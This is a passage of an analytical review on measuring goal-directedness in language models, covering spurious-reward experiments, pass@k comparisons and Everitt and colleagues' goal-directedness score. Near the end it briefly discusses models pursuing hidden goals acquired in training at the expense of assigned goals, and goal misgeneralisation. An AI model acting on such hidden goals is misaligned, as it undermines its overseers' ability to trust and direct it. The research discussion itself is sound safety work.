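The requirement therefore gives opposite results depending on which copy of the weights you check. A single step nearly satisfies it in the precise copy, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained model, still fails it in the coarse copy after more than 8,000 steps. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86 per cent of its weights were unchanged. Neither result measures how well the reward has shaped the model's behaviour.

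An experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues gives a further reason to reject the requirement that every weight must change. They repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models matched the originals in 94.0 and 90.5 per cent of their weights, and in all of them under a tolerance ten times larger. The new model from the mathematics run scored 72.2 per cent on a standard test, compared with 69.8 for the original. The requirement would exclude both new models, although freezing the weights did not harm their performance.

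The share of weights that change seems to depend more on how familiar the training text is than on the training method. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers it had written itself left about 90 per cent of the weights unchanged, as in reinforcement learning. Training with a preference-based method on unfamiliar text left only about 7 per cent unchanged. A model that hardly changes may therefore have needed little change to earn its reward.

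### Abilities that the model had before training

Unlike an untrained corridor learner, whose policy is arbitrary, a pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and can already solve many problems. If the trained set required no training, this model would belong to it for the goal of giving right answers and also for the goal of giving wrong ones. The model would also look competent at giving right answers, so competence after a little reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the reward has had any effect.

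In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how much of a trained model's ability was present before training. They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after training with rewards from an automatic checker. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. For example, a model might initially solve problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, then after training solve A in 90 per cent and never solve B. With one attempt at each, its average success would rise from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, the original model would almost always solve both problems, while the trained one would solve only A.

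The real models showed this pattern. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, success in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while success within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because among the hardest solvable problems in one set, the original model had found the right answer to 25, and for 24 of these at least one attempt contained correct reasoning.

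Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, k, even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution. This is the same problem as with zero training, because nearly anything counts as within a model's reach if mere possibility is enough. They avoid it by using numbers of attempts that people can actually run, up to 1,024. They chose this limit on practical grounds rather than deriving it from a theory of learning.

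Even if training added no abilities, it could still have made the model more directed at its reward. Training rewarded a correct answer in each attempt, and the trained models gave correct answers more often. The fall in pass@256 means that they became worse at finding at least one solution in many tries, a different goal that training did not reward. The result does undermine the inference from a model's skill to the strength of its training, since much of the skill came from pretraining.

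The claim that reinforcement learning adds no abilities is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can add them when training follows a curriculum. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a model trained with correct rewards on uncontaminated calculation problems surpassed a best-of-16 baseline. This result may be compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings, because some of their original models needed hundreds of attempts, far more than sixteen, to catch up with the trained versions. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's worked solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve. They left open whether much longer reinforcement learning, or training on tasks with many steps, would do the same. Their results cover models with at most 32 billion weights, so they don't settle the question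 for today's largest agents.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Replacing the reward with a useless one is a more direct way to find out what it contributes. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
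|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A coin toss is not a goal in Shimi's sense, because it doesn't favour any set of states. Yet rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models, however, gained little from spurious rewards such as this one, or became worse.

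Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a habit from pretraining. In about 65 per cent of its answers, the Qwen model reasoned by writing program code, although it couldn't run any. These answers were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, and the others 28.0 per cent. Training raised the share of code to over 90 per cent, whichever spurious reward the model received. If each kind of answer had kept its accuracy, using code every time would have raised the score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9 per cent. The other half or so of the improvement under random rewards must have come from higher accuracy within one or both kinds of answer, or from a change in which problems the model solved with code.

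Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, even though they are as likely to discourage a habit as to encourage it. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.02, clipping removes the incentive to raise it above 0.024 or lower it below 0.016. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the lower limit is 0.68, but the upper limit is 1.02, which is unreachable. Clipping therefore limits decreases but not increases for common tokens, so random rewards favour whatever the model already tends to do.

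Others doubt that clipping explains much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, sets out two rival explanations:

- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B.
- The initial strength of the model may matter more than the algorithm. On this view the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal, and random rewards also help some models outside the Qwen family.

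According to the review, the question is open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises what the starting model can reach from the information in its input. It describes an OLMo-2 model trained for 500 steps on strings of random tokens with random rewards. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

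Rewording a prompt can improve a model's performance almost as much as training does. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt improved the Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 per cent over its default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that anyone who claims that reinforcement learning improves reasoning should at least show that it beats prompting with a few examples, which requires no training. Some of the reported gains may therefore arise because the model's earlier ability was poorly measured.

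These experiments resemble the retraining test applied to the corridor learner, except that they change the reward instead of the effects of actions. If the reward for correct answers directs a model towards them, replacing it should make a large difference. Replacing it with a coin toss made a difference of only 7.7 points for Qwen on MATH-500. The result of rewarding wrong answers is more striking, because a model directed at that reward would presumably have become less accurate. However, the researchers used only training problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong, so this reward may have had little influence on problems it could already solve. Equal accuracy also doesn't prove that two policies are alike, because they may succeed on different problems.

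The reward matters more on new problems. In Shao and colleagues' tests on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. On the uncontaminated problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, the Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards, and its performance collapsed with inverted ones. So the same model can pass the retraining test on one set of problems and do badly on another. Requiring a minimum amount of training would not have revealed this, because the runs with useless rewards had as many steps as the run with correct ones.

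### Scoring a model against its own abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, leave training out of the definition altogether. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they score it as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of random actions, and R* is the best average result that a system with the same relevant abilities could get. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, 0 means it does as well as chance, and a negative score means it does worse than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers have misjudged its abilities.

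In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Block heights range evenly from 5 to 10 centimetres, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres and a tower of the best two averages 17.5. Suppose one model measures the blocks well enough to average 17, but its towers average 16.5. It scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A second model measures less accurately and could average at most 16. If it does average 16, it scores 1, because it makes full use of its ability. Shimi wanted a measure to allow a model that builds shorter towers to score higher, and maximum entropy goal-directedness, which ranks policies by their results, does not.

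To estimate R*, the researchers test each ability separately and then simulate a system that uses all of them. For the tower, they first ask the model to find the height of a single block from noisy measurements, as many as it likes, and record its errors. The simulation adds such errors to the true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The full set has four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
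|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks | Measuring |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | The same, but also build the towers despite random errors and distractions | The same three, and building |
| Combined | The same, but with heights unknown at the start | All of these |

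Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks from three to five. No model clearly reached full goal-directedness in information gathering or the combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their uncertainty ranges included full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro output a note that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once.

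The scores also differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well in it as in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. The order of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened them, but encouragement alone didn't raise its performance to the level its abilities allowed.

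A long conversation can also make a model perform worse, which might look like a lack of effort. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the work themselves, so length did not fully explain their weaker performance.

The score needs no minimum amount of training because it compares a model with systems of equal ability, however they were trained. But the difficult choice is then how to measure ability. The researchers have to assume that a short subtask demands less goal-directedness than a long task. If a model takes only two measurements in both the subtask and the full task, the subtask underestimates how well it can measure, and the model can score 1 despite being equally careless in both. The researchers must also assume that the model sees how the subtasks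 fit together. In three of the four tasks, all the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

The formula is also undefined in the case that motivated focus. If AlphaGo loses every game to AlphaZero even when it makes full use of its abilities, then R, R₀ and R* are all equal and the score is 0 divided by 0. The measure can score a weak player only when trying gives that player some chance of a better result. Counting the margin of defeat in Go instead of wins could avoid this, but it would change the goal.

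These results are for models that newer ones have replaced, and they exclude reasoning models, which tended to invent the environment's replies. They show that the method can separate effort from success in simple tasks, but not how goal-directed current agents are. Everitt and colleagues call for tests on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

### The dispute over objectivity and internal evidence

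Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a score of this kind describes how well a system fits the model researchers have chosen for it, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time, and much of their behaviour fits all three. Likewise, if an agent has to block access to a server, someone must decide whether blocking it for an hour is enough.

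Their other examples concern agents that respond to each other. Suppose two mice can smell cheese and watch each other move. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, the second mouse needs a view of what the first is trying to do, which may depend on what the first expects of the second. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that modelling this in full quickly becomes intractable. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by using blocks, which don't respond strategically, but many agents will have to deal with people and other agents.

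This is a good argument against treating a score as a property that a system has regardless of how anyone measures it, but a weaker argument against measuring at all. Once researchers have fixed the tasks, subtasks and baseline, others can repeat the test and should get similar scores. The agreement between the four tasks is modest evidence that the scores don't depend only on how one test was set up. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. They also suggest that comparing a system with its own abilities could in theory avoid some odd results, such as a stone that "craves" cheese. But a stone gets 0/0 from Everitt and colleagues' formula, just as AlphaGo does, so the formula can't show that the stone lacks a goal.

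Researchers have reason to examine a model's internal mechanisms because behaviour covers only the situations that somebody has tried. A model that remembers an answer and a model that works it out look the same on an old problem but may differ on a new one. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) investigates this difference inside Qwen models, on the hypothesis that spurious rewards switch them from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If researchers could identify such a switch reliably, they could predict failure on new problems without finding those problems first. Internal evidence might also help with goal misgeneralisation, where two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

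Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that networks contain goals that can be found. Different networks can implement the same goal in different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is in effect searching for cheese, although nothing inside it represents cheese. They also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task instead of representing a particular goal.

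To support their argument, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained a second program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned, and the program did no better than chance. This is limited evidence about goals in language models, because the networks only classified data points and didn't act in pursuit of anything. Raw weights are also harder to interpret than what a network computes as it runs. Many arrangements of weights can produce the same computation, so a program may fail to identify the task even when the weights contain that information. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the program may be at fault, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

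Neither behavioural nor internal evidence is sufficient by itself. The counts of changed weights are internal evidence, but they reveal almost nothing about what a model aims at. An internal feature becomes evidence of a goal only when researchers show that changing it alters behaviour as a change of goal would, which requires behavioural tests.

### What a score would tell someone assessing risk

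Rohin Shah, one of Everitt's co-authors, thinks a definition of goal-directedness should serve the argument about AI risk. Grace's version of that argument depends on how competently a system pursues its goals, and Everitt and colleagues' score measures one part of this. Under their formula, a model's gain over random play equals its score multiplied by the gain its abilities allow. A model that could gain 100 points and scores 0.5 gains 50, while a model that could gain only 10 and scores 1 gains 10. The less goal-directed model has the greater effect, so a risk assessor needs to know both a model's score and the gain its abilities allow.

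A high score would mean that separate tests of a model's abilities are a good guide to what it will do in a larger task of the same kind. A model with a low score would currently do worse in the larger task than those tests suggest. Further training or even a more encouraging prompt may bring out some of the unused ability, so a low score should not reassure the assessor.

A low score can also have several causes, with different implications. The model may not have understood how to combine the subtasks, or it may have been following another aim, such as keeping its answers short, which developers often train for. A model that pursued a hidden goal at the expense of the assigned one would also score low. Everitt and colleagues measure directedness only towards the goal in the prompt, and they state that their scores do not cover goals acquired in training. The scores therefore don't show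 whether a model aims at its training reward or at something that merely correlated with it.

A high score can be desirable, and a low score isn't always a fault. People want an assistant to work hard on the tasks they give it, but they also want it to make money without committing fraud. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles depend on this kind of partial goal-directedness. A model that could increase its return by committing fraud but refuses to do so will score below 1. To interpret the score, an assessor would have to know which means the model left unused and why.

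Grace's argument also concerns what systems will do in untested circumstances, and persistence is not enough to show that. As one extra measure, Everitt and colleagues count how many times a model measures a block before answering. They warn that models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so this count can't distinguish deliberate effort from habit. A version of the devaluation test could do so if, halfway through the task, the experimenter told the model that the user now wants the shortest tower. A model working for the user's goal should start looking for the shortest blocks, while one that kept building the tallest tower would be behaving like the heavily trained rats.
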